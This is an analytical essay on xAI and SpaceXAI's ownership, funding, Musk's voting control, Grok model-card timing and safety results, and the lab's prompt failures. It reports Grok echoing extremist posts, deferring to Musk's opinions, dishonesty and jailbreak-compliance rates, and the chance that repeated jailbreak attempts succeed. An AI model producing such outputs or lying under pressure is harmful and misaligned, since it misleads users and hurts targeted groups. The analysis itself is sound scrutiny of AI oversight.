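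OpenAI's dependence on Musk created a different kind of risk. A donor who pays most of a lab's bills can suddenly lose patience and withdraw, and any caution that his money makes possible may end when the funding does. OpenAI survived Musk's withdrawal because its bills were still small enough for Hoffman to cover. Few individuals could cover billions of dollars a year, and a lab with expenses that large that lost its main backer would have to accept whatever terms the next one offered.

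## xAI's owners and money, from its founding to the SpaceX listing

Musk has controlled xAI from the start, unlike OpenAI, where he supplied much of the early money but lacked the votes to control the lab. Outside investors and lenders paid for most of xAI's first three years. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June.

### From a pause letter to outside investors

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk had registered xAI in Nevada earlier that month. He announced the company in July, and it released its first model, Grok-1, in November. He could still have signed sincerely, because someone can support a joint pause and still compete if other labs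 don't stop. But his signature gives no reason to expect him to be cautious when other labs are not.

xAI began as a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 it had given up that status, as CNBC found from Nevada state records in 2025. The legal loss was probably small, since such missions are hard to enforce. Still, the change is a real example of the critics' point that a lab under a founder's control can drop its public commitments. It also came in the year that Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission.

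xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. The investors it named included Valor Equity Partners, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In mid-2025 it raised about $10 billion, half of it debt, and SpaceX reportedly supplied $2 billion of the rest. A $20 billion round followed in January 2026, including $2 billion from Tesla.

Together, these rounds brought in about $37 billion of equity. Musk's other companies supplied about $4 billion, and even that was largely other people's money, since Musk owns only about a fifth of Tesla. xAI did not announce how much he invested himself, but even if it was $5 billion, outsiders supplied about three-quarters of the total. So although Musk controlled xAI, most of its funding came from other people, except perhaps in its first months.

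xAI relied on leases as well as equity, renting much of its computing equipment. SpaceX disclosed three leases with Valor that commit an xAI subsidiary to pay about $20.2 billion in total. The subsidiary paid $885 million in 2025 and $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board and has a financial interest in xAI's ability to pay, which may make him less independent in judging whether a costly delay is justified.

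### Two mergers with Musk on both sides

In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in exchange for shares. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, after subtracting X's $12 billion of debt. He had spent a great deal of his own money buying Twitter in 2022, but that money went to Twitter's former shareholders. In the merger, xAI gained X's users, a continuing supply of posts to train on and X's debts, but little cash for chips.

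SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, again with shares. The deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). xAI's owners therefore received about a fifth of the combined company. SpaceX accounted for both mergers as deals between companies under common control. Musk was on both sides of each deal, and overpaying for xAI would have moved wealth from SpaceX's other shareholders to xAI's.

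After the second merger, the lab's funding came from a parent company with its own income instead of from private funding rounds. The lab took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026. SpaceX now reports the lab's results in a segment called "Super Intelligence", which also includes X and the computer rental business.

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June 2026. The company raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, both records for a listing, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Before the listing, Fortune estimated that debt repayments and a purchase of radio spectrum from EchoStar would leave less than $18 billion of the proceeds for the AI buildout.

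### How many votes Musk has

SpaceX has two classes of voting shares. Class A shares, the kind it sold to the public, carry one vote each, and class B shares carry ten. Press reports have put Musk's part of the votes anywhere from 79% to 85%. The ownership table in SpaceX's amended prospectus of 3 June gives 84.4% after the listing. It credits him with 849 million class A shares and 5,569 million class B shares, which together carry

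849 million + 10 × 5,569 million ≈ 56.5 billion votes

out of about 67.0 billion.

The lower figures leave out some of Musk's shares. The table includes 350 million class B shares that he has options to buy and 1.3 billion restricted shares that he can already vote but will keep only if SpaceX meets certain targets.

| What the count includes | Musk's votes | All votes | Musk's part |
|---|---|---|---|
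| Options and restricted shares | 56.5 billion | 67.0 billion | 84.4% |
| Restricted shares but not options | 53.0 billion | 64.3 billion | 82.4% |
| Neither | 40.0 billion | 50.5 billion | 79% |

The middle row matches the figure on the prospectus's cover, which uses a slightly different count of other people's shares. After the listing, he has about 48% of the equity if the options and restricted shares are included, and about 40% if they are not. The Next Web's 42% is close to his stake before the listing, excluding those options and restricted shares.

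A later filing showed that Musk held 48.4% of SpaceX's shares and more than 85% of the votes on 30 June, according to 金融界's *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026). SpaceX then bought Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, for $60 billion in shares. The deal reduced Musk's share of the votes by less than one percentage point.

The restricted shares carry almost a fifth of all the votes, and Musk may never earn them. Ervine (2026) explains in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* that a billion of them depend on SpaceX reaching certain market values and founding a colony of a million people on Mars. The other 300 million replaced an award he held at xAI. Those depend on market value and on data centres in space with a capacity of 100 terawatts, which gives Musk a reason to expand AI computing quickly. Ervine lists no condition about the safety of the models.

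### Who could overrule him

Only a majority of the class B votes can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman, and he holds about 93% of the class B shares. Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. Musk holds a majority of the combined votes, so he can choose the rest.

Musk would keep those class B rights even if he lost his overall majority of votes. Other people hold about 384 million class B shares. As long as they keep theirs and Musk holds more than they do, he can prevent his own removal and elect most of the board. That would take about 3% of the company, whereas he would need 9.1% to hold a majority of all votes through ten-vote shares alone. SpaceX can issue new class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. Its charter also allows 10 billion shares with no votes, which could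 bring in outside money without diluting his voting power.

Even as a controlled company, SpaceX must have an independent audit committee, which will review most deals between SpaceX and Musk or his other companies. This review gives shareholders some protection against self-dealing, but it does not cover whether a Grok model is ready for release.

Shareholders also face strict limits on making proposals. A shareholder who wanted a vote on testing Grok before each release would first need to hold $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months. They would then have to seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold less than a fifth of the votes in total, so the proposer would have to ask Musk for support.

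SpaceX shareholders must first take claims to the Texas Business Court, and arbitration applies only if a court finally rules that the dispute does not belong there, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*, reported instead that every claim would have to go to binding arbitration. The ban on class actions may matter more than the arbitration rule because it appears to apply in every forum. The bylaws also waive jury trials. It is uncertain whether courts will enforce all of these terms, and the few that have considered a class action ban without an arbitration clause have reached different conclusions.

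A shareholder who wants to sue the directors on the company's behalf needs 3% of the shares, alone or as part of a group, which was about $53 billion of stock at the listing price. Tully suggested that only Musk would probably own enough. Valor's funds also own enough, at almost 4%, but their founder is a director whom the suit might name. Under Texas law, according to Ervine, the plaintiff would also have to show something like fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. A careless decision to release a model would probably not be enough.

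These limits cover disputes between shareholders and the company. They do not stop people harmed by Grok from suing, and they do not bind regulators.

The California pension fund CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State, all large public investors, objected before the listing. In a May 2026 letter to Musk and two of his deputies, they called the plan the "most management-favorable governance structure ever brought to the U.S. markets" at such a scale. They complained that ordinary shareholders would carry most of the economic risk without a say, that Musk could be dismissed only if he voted against himself, and that the limits on lawsuits would remove a deterrent to misconduct. As Tully reports them, the objections concerned investors' rights and money. Like index funds, such investors have some reason to worry about harm that Grok does elsewhere, but they did not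 get the voting power to act on it.

SpaceX argues that its takeover defences will discourage coercive or inadequate bids and force buyers to negotiate with the board, which could bring shareholders better terms. It expects the limits on lawsuits to make the application of Texas law more consistent, and the protections for directors to help it recruit good candidates. It concedes that the defences might deter a sale that shareholders would want, and that the lawsuit rules could make claims more expensive.

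The argument against hostile bids is reasonable for a company whose projects take decades, and Goshen and Hamdani made the same argument for founders with a long-term vision. It is a weaker defence of the rules on removal and lawsuits, because a founder could be safe from a hostile bidder and still face dismissal by independent directors, or a class action after misleading investors.

### Who pays for Grok now

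In 2025, AI accounted for $12.7 billion of SpaceX's $20.7 billion in capital spending, or 61%. SpaceX calculated those figures as if it had already owned xAI and X that year. The amounts have grown quickly since then.

| Period | AI revenue | AI capital spending | AI's part of all capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $12.7 billion | 61% |
| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion | $7.7 billion | 76% |
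| April to June 2026 | $2.6 billion | $15.8 billion | 86% |
| July to September 2026 | $7.6 billion | $16.4 billion | 84% |

The AI segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The loss fell to $1.3 billion in the second quarter, according to ICT Business. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports a third-quarter operating profit of $2.79 billion for SpaceX as a whole. The segment that includes Starlink, the satellite internet service, earned $2.37 billion of that, so rockets and AI together made about $420 million, after losing about $1.8 billion the quarter before.

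Renting computers to other companies has become a large part of SpaceX's AI business. Anthropic, a direct competitor of SpaceXAI, reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the segment's third-quarter revenue. Google and the startup Reflection AI are also customers. The exact revenue split is hard to check because, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), SpaceX's filing did not identify its customers' industries.

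In 2025, Starlink's segment had $7.2 billion in adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and spent $4.2 billion on its own equipment, which left about $3 billion. By the same rough measure, the AI segment needed $14 billion, so Starlink could have covered only about a fifth of it. The rest has to come from computing customers, lenders and share sales.

SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). In October its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told analysts to expect capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the last quarter of 2026 (Boucher, *SpaceX Q3 2026*, 2026). At that rate, $100 billion would pay for about eight months of capital spending. SpaceX also has income and can borrow, so it is not about to run out of cash, but it still needs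 outside money. Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that its debt will grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

### What the listing changed in the pressures on the lab

SpaceXAI is probably under less pressure than xAI was to release a new Grok model to attract investors. Before the merger, a weak model could have damaged xAI's next funding round. Now a delay loses the company some subscriptions and prestige, but it still receives rent from Anthropic and income from Starlink. The early investors' need to cash out also matters less, since they can eventually sell their shares on the stock market. SpaceXAI can therefore delay a release by three months for safety more easily than xAI could.

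However, other payments, including those on the Valor leases, fall due whether or not Grok is ready, and a company that plans to borrow hundreds of billions of dollars has to convince lenders that its AI business will grow. The dependence on rent also creates a new risk, because if Anthropic moved to other data centres, SpaceXAI would have expensive idle computers and a stronger reason to sell Grok quickly. Anthropic could in principle use its position as a large customer to ask for safety commitments, but there is no public sign that it has.

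Public shareholders have so far had little apparent influence over SpaceX's spending. In August the company reported second-quarter capital spending of $18.4 billion, compared with the roughly $13 billion analysts had expected, and the figure moved the share price, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By then the shares had lost about half their value since their June peak, and investors were worried about the AI spending and whether Musk had oversold Grok, as Fortune (2026) reported. Johnsen told investors to expect similar spending in the third and fourth quarters, then in October roughly doubled his fourth-quarter forecast.

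A low share price still affects Musk somewhat. It means that purchases like Cursor take more shares, and it reduces his wealth, which he cannot protect by selling because his SpaceX shares are locked up until 2027. But he cannot lose his job over it. Its effect on safety is also uncertain, since investors disappointed with Grok may want a better model sooner rather than a safer one later.

The listing's clearest benefit to outsiders is disclosure. SpaceX now publishes quarterly accounts and has to tell investors about serious risks, including the investigations and lawsuits over Grok's output. It has a legal reason to be frank, because investors can sue over risks that a company hid from them. But a warning in a prospectus does not commit anyone to fix the problem, and it can protect the company by showing that shareholders knew about it. Financial reporting rules do not require SpaceXAI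 to publish its safety tests. The accounts also combine Grok with X and the computing business, so outsiders cannot tell how much a delay to a Grok model would cost.

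## Which Grok models came with safety documents

SpaceX's accounts contain little about how its AI lab tests Grok, so outsiders have to rely on the lab's model cards. xAI published no safety results for its earliest models. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the model's card six weeks later. Some later models had a card from the first day. In July 2026 the trade press correctly reported that Grok 4.5 had launched without a card, but one followed within a week.

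### The record, model by model

Most release dates below come from the announcements list on the lab's website, where it now calls itself SpaceXSI (2026). The table leaves out image, voice and coding-only models, as well as Grok 4.1 Fast, a variant of Grok 4.1.

| Model | Release | First card | Gap | Safety tests in the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 3 November 2023 | At launch | None | No results |
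| Grok-1.5 | 28 March 2024 (announced) | No known card | – | – |
| Grok-2 | 13 August 2024 (beta) | No known card | – | – |
| Grok 3 | 19 February 2025 (beta) | No known card | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | Malicious use, loss of control |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None | Abuse and other safety-relevant behaviour |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None | Refusals, input filters |
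| Grok 4.20 | Not on the lab's list | 7 April 2026 | Unclear | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control |
| Grok 4.3 | By 15 May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days | Hacking, biology and chemistry, jailbreaks, refusals, honesty, bias |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None | As for Grok 4.5, without bias |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | No known card | – | – |

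Grok-1's one-page model card mentioned adversarial testing by early users but gave no results. In *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) noted that xAI had not publicly disclosed safety testing for the versions before Grok 4 either.

The lab's list omits Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, so it is hard to tell whether their documents were on time. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, Grok 4.3 was in use by 15 May 2026, when the lab retired the original Grok 4 and moved its users to the newer model.

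The list is misleading for Grok 4.5 because it makes the card appear to precede the launch. It puts the announcement on 16 July, two days after the date on the card. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July, and the card itself names several products in which customers could already use the model. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, was therefore right that the lab had launched it without a card. However, SpaceXAI did not add Grok 4.5 to X and its consumer apps until 22 July, so most ordinary users got the model after the card.

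Whether Grok 4.7 came with a card is less certain. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported that the company claimed record scores on two safety benchmarks, one for malicious biology requests and one for hacking requests. Deutscher did not mention a card, but one may still exist.

A model card published on the day a model is announced can still come after people have started using the model. xAI quietly gave preliminary builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users in the first half of November 2025, but published the card only with the official announcement on 17 November.

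### The dispute over Grok 4

xAI presented Grok 4 in an hour-long demonstration on 9 July 2025. Musk called it "better than Ph.D. level", and nobody mentioned the antisemitic posts that Grok had made the day before, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Paying subscribers and software developers could use the model at once. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that xAI expected developers to build on Grok but had not even supplied a model card.

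Safety researchers at two competitors then publicly criticized xAI. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He wrote that he had hesitated to comment on a competitor, but that "it's not about competition". He complained that there was no system card and no information about tests for dangerous capabilities, and that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. He could not tell whether xAI had done any safety training. He also objected to Grok's "companion mode", which he thought would amplify emotional dependence.

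Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs, Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own, but wrote that they at least did something to assess safety before release and documented the findings, whereas "xAI does not."

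Marks accused xAI of both publishing nothing and testing nothing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, wrote that it was "false" that xAI had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI's press office did not tell Nolan whether xAI had a card or would publish one.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August. It covers two categories of risk, malicious use of the model and loss of control over it. The card supports Hendrycks to some extent, since it shows that xAI did test Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. But a document published six weeks after a launch is weak evidence of what the lab knew on launch day. xAI could have finished every test by 9 July and been slow to write them up, or it could have run some of them after the criticism.

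If a lab skips safety tests, nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, including the person who decides to release it. If it tests but publishes nothing, it may still have made a good decision, but outsiders cannot check, including customers who want to add their own protections. The most likely account of July 2025 is that xAI ran at least some tests but published none of the results in time. Marks also asked whether xAI had done the tests properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Nobody outside xAI could answer those questions from a bare assurance that tests took place.

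Marks also pointed to behaviour that a card might have described. When people asked Grok 4 about political subjects such as Israel and Palestine, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. xAI acknowledged this and explained that the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company quickly corrected the behaviour by changing the model's instructions, and it published the change, but only after customers had found the problem.

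Some of the missing information came from Microsoft, a customer that sells access to other companies' models, including Grok 4, and tests them itself. In its catalogue entry *Grok 4*, Microsoft warned that its evaluations had found the model "less aligned" than others in the same programme, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on tests of safety and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. Microsoft could warn about Grok 4 or refuse to sell it, but could not stop xAI from offering it elsewhere.

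### The safety framework

xAI had promised more openness a year before Grok 4. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other labs in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which they would disclose their models' capabilities, name inappropriate uses and be transparent about risk assessments. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable.

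xAI did publish a framework that February, but only as a draft. It applied to future models that the company was not yet developing, so it put no limits on Grok 3, which came out the same month. xAI said that it would revise the draft within three months. That deadline passed on 10 May without a new version, and two months later xAI released Grok 4. The final text, the Risk Management Framework, has the same date as Grok 4's card, 20 August 2025. Although xAI wrote in the card that it was following this framework, it had not adopted the final version when it released the model.

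The adopted framework had numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous help that it should refuse. *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet* describes this as a measurable policy and better than vague reassurance. That is fair, but the limit is not very strict. Suppose a model answers 5% of dangerous requests and a determined user can rephrase a request so that each attempt has an independent chance of success. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one answer is

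1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. Filters and account bans can also stop a user before the twentieth attempt. Still, a patient attacker can have a good chance of succeeding even when the average refusal rate looks high.

xAI's framework also required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that pressures a model to lie and checks whether it contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Grok 4 scored 43% and Grok 4.1 scored up to 49%, so both passed. A limit this high is unlikely to delay many releases, and xAI already had a model to measure when it wrote the limit.

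xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced this text on 31 December 2025. It groups model behaviour under abuse potential (for example, how easily a model can be jailbroken), concerning propensities such as deceiving the user, and dual-use capabilities such as hacking. It also refers to outside standards, including the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, which xAI said it considers in annual reviews.

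### What the recent cards contain

The cards from late 2025 describe xAI's protections as well as its tests. In the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI stated that it had evaluated the model before release and that it added a fixed reminder of its safety policy to every request from outside software. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes filters that reject certain requests before they reach the model, including those about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

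xAI reused the refusal test from Grok 4's card for Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), Grok 4.20 as well. Reusing a test lets readers compare one model with the next. But the test is an internal collection of prompts, so outsiders cannot judge how hard they are, and a lab that keeps training against the same kinds of prompts may improve its score more than its safety. For Grok 4.20, xAI also gave outside testers early access.

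SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 is longer than the early one-page documents, but its stated main purpose is to describe the model's capabilities. In the 20 July version, safety takes up 8 of 28 pages. The results look good on the whole. When attacked with jailbreaks, Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of requests it should have refused. If attempts are independent, as assumed above, at least one in 20 attempts would succeed about 14% of the time. The model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests.

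The claims about biological knowledge are harder to accept. With its safeguards switched off, Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In a trial by the test's creators, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own areas. SpaceXAI nevertheless called the model's knowledge "sub-threshold" and wrote that it would give limited help to someone already trained. Neither this card nor the next gives a number for the threshold, so a reader cannot check the claim from either card. The high score is a reason to explain the threshold, even though a written test does not prove that a model could help someone produce a weapon.

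Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% on dishonesty, compared with up to 49% for Grok 4.1, but SpaceXAI had changed the grading. Its new version, MASK-Rectified, does not count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That may be a sensible correction, but without Grok 4.1's score under the new rules, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

SpaceXAI has also had to correct its cards. The first version of the Grok 4.5 card gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of zero on a hacking test because Opus had refused to take part. Six days later, SpaceXAI replaced the zero with 78.1%, a score measured without safeguards and close to Grok's own 80.4%. The same revision changed the scores for a web research test to those from an unrelated database test, apparently through a copying error. Within five days of releasing Grok 4.6, the lab corrected its safety results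 on hacking requests, self-harm and honesty. The changelog does not give the old numbers. Publishing corrections is much better than leaving errors in place, but so many in so short a time suggest that the lab prepared the cards in a hurry.

SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 is better in several ways. It came out on release day, cites the safety framework by name, and reports that outside evaluators confirmed the lab's findings on hacking ability after testing the model without restrictions. It also includes results that got worse:

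| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance under standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Compliance on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Failures on self-harm conversations | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Dishonesty (MASK-Rectified) | 0.67% | 1.90% |

But the new card drops the test for political and other bias, in which Grok 4.5 had shown bias in 20.4% of cases. This was the least flattering behavioural result, and removing it is a bad sign in a lab whose owner promotes Grok as truth-seeking, though SpaceXAI may have been redesigning the test.

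Both cards also include little about whether Grok might resist control. Their sections on behaviour cover honesty and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and the Grok 4.5 card also covers bias. For comparison, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also covers sabotage and whether the model recognised that it was being evaluated. SpaceXAI does test how well Grok can help build its successors, but presents this as a selling point. In one trial, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to speed up its own operation. It worked through 297 ideas and proposed seven code changes, three of which the lab adopted. The gains were small, at most about 3%. Other labs treat this kind of ability as a risk to monitor as well as an advantage, because AI that speeds up AI research could leave people less time to find dangerous behaviour.

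Grok 4.6 refused dangerous biology requests less often in outside tests than in the lab's own. LatchBio built 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but hid a biological hazard in attached data or mislabelled files. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of them, although it had refused every dangerous biology request in SpaceXAI's internal test. It also completed 64.8% of routine tasks. No other model in the comparison scored above 50% on both measures, according to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026). In the same article, SpaceXAI wrote that it considers wrongly refusing useful biology work as serious a risk as helping someone misuse biology. A lab with that view will probably set looser filters than one that fears misuse more.

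### What the law requires

Publishing a card was voluntary in the United States until California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report must summarize the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Companies must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

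xAI published its revised framework the day before the law took effect, and Longterm Wiki describes it as a step to comply with the act. The law's timing rule creates an awkward question about Grok 4.5. If the model was above the computing threshold, which is likely for a flagship of its size, California required a report by 8 July, and the card came on 14 July. The lab may have met the requirement with another page on its website, because the law does not demand a document called a model card. If it did not, the report was late. The same question applies to Grok 4.7, which SpaceX says has a new base model and which would therefore be hard to describe as a minor update.

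A fine of $1 million is also tiny for SpaceX, whose AI segment spent more than $16 billion on equipment in the third quarter of 2026, so it hardly raises *s*, the share of the harm that falls on the lab. The law's main effect is probably to make a missing report harder to defend, since the omission can break the law as well as embarrass the lab.

The European Union has a separate code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized other parts of the code as harmful to innovation. Labs that sign that chapter commit to keeping a safety framework, assessing the most serious risks and sending the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. They don't have to publish the full report,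 so EU regulators may have information about Grok that isn't in the cards.

Companies that skip a chapter of the code still have to obey the AI Act. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models on 2 August 2026. Ten days later, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 with a card and its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which it updated that day to cover the new model. The timing suggests that the lab now prepares some documents for regulators in advance. But in December 2025, xAI sued California over a different state law that requires developers to summarize their training data.

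### How other labs compare

xAI was not alone in releasing models without documents. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first card about three weeks later, having called the early version experimental. Neither lab answers to a single founder. Grok 4's six-week gap was longer than Google's, and xAI could not use OpenAI's excuse, since it had announced Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world. The larger difference is that Google and OpenAI had already published safety results for other leading models, while xAI had almost none to show.

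A thorough card does not guarantee a safe model either. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked across its protections. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public had a detailed account of the testing but still had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

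Independent tests suggest that Grok's safety problems extend beyond its documentation. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that Grok 4.1 Fast and the Chinese model Doubao 1.8 were among the weakest models under adversarial attack. The most robust model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, stayed safe in 82% of cases even under the most effective attacks. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 safety index found that none of the major AI companies, including xAI, was managing the risks adequately.

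Results from a lab's own tests are harder to interpret than results from independent tests. In its card for Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI reported that the model scored 84% on the company's own test of whether a model is honest about the work it has finished, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. But a lab that designs its own test can choose, even without meaning to, the kinds of honesty its model is good at.

### Musk's control and the missing cards

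Nobody inside xAI could overrule Musk, so the late and missing model cards are consistent with the critics' view that founder control removes a check. They do not show that he decided against publishing, or even that he considered the question. A small team in a hurry could also have published cards late or not at all under a hired chief executive.

Barak's comparison also weakens the link between founder control and missing safety documents. He named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as labs that customarily publish such information. Zuckerberg controls Meta, and in July 2025 Liang controlled and funded DeepSeek, so founders with a majority of the votes can and do publish. OpenAI and Google have also released models before their cards, so an ordinary board doesn't guarantee that a lab will publish on time.

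xAI's own record is more useful here than a comparison with other labs, because Musk's control hardly changed between 2023 and 2026 while the safety documents changed a great deal. xAI published no results for Grok 3 and published Grok 4's six weeks late, but it had model cards ready on release day for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1. Something other than Musk's voting control must explain that improvement. Public criticism is a plausible explanation, because the change came within weeks of it. The EU's first obligations for these models also took effect in August 2025, and large customers had started to ask about safety. A controlling founder can also stop responding to such pressure, and the report for Grok 4.5 was six days late after California had made timely reports a legal requirement.

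Money does not explain the pattern any better. xAI was raising about $10 billion when it released Grok 4, so it had a reason to hurry. Its parent had just raised $75 billion from the public when Grok 4.5 came out, and the card was still late, though by days instead of weeks. Musk's own fortune was not the lab's main source of capital in either case, so we cannot tell from these releases whether a lab funded mainly by its founder would document its models more carefully.

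The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 do not describe a case in which tests found a serious danger and Musk then decided whether to delay the release. Such a case would be better evidence about the effect of his control. The cards also do not name the person who approved each release or mention any test result that delayed it.

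## Grok's public failures and who made the decisions

The model cards from Musk's lab don't name anyone, so the best public evidence about who makes decisions there comes from Grok's failures. Reporters, former employees and state attorneys general have tried to establish who was responsible for them. There is good evidence that Musk pushed for a chatbot with more users and fewer limits, but nobody has published evidence that he personally ordered any of the specific changes that went wrong.

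### Faulty instructions

Grok's early failures mostly came from its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Changing the prompt takes minutes and needs no new training, so a single employee can alter what Grok tells every user unless someone else has to approve the change.

In February 2025, X users noticed a new instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" made it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

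On 14 May 2025 Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that there is an organised campaign to kill the country's white people, in replies to X posts on unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation early on the 14th, and that the new text told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company removed the text within a day but did not name the person. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had promoted similar claims on X. That gives him a motive, but any employee who wanted to please him also knew his views. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review of every change and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

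On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Outsiders first blamed the published prompt. Willison suspected two lines that told Grok to assume media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But in its post-mortem on 12 July, xAI blamed different instructions, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". xAI had promised openness in May, but Willison noted that it had left these instructions out of the prompts it published.

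xAI apologised and said that the faulty instructions had been active for about 16 hours, during which Grok echoed extremist posts by X users. It insisted that the underlying model was not at fault. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, found that hard to believe, because a small change to the prompt does not push other companies' models into racism. Even if the new instructions set off the posts, he argued, xAI must have been looser about safety than its competitors for them to have that effect.

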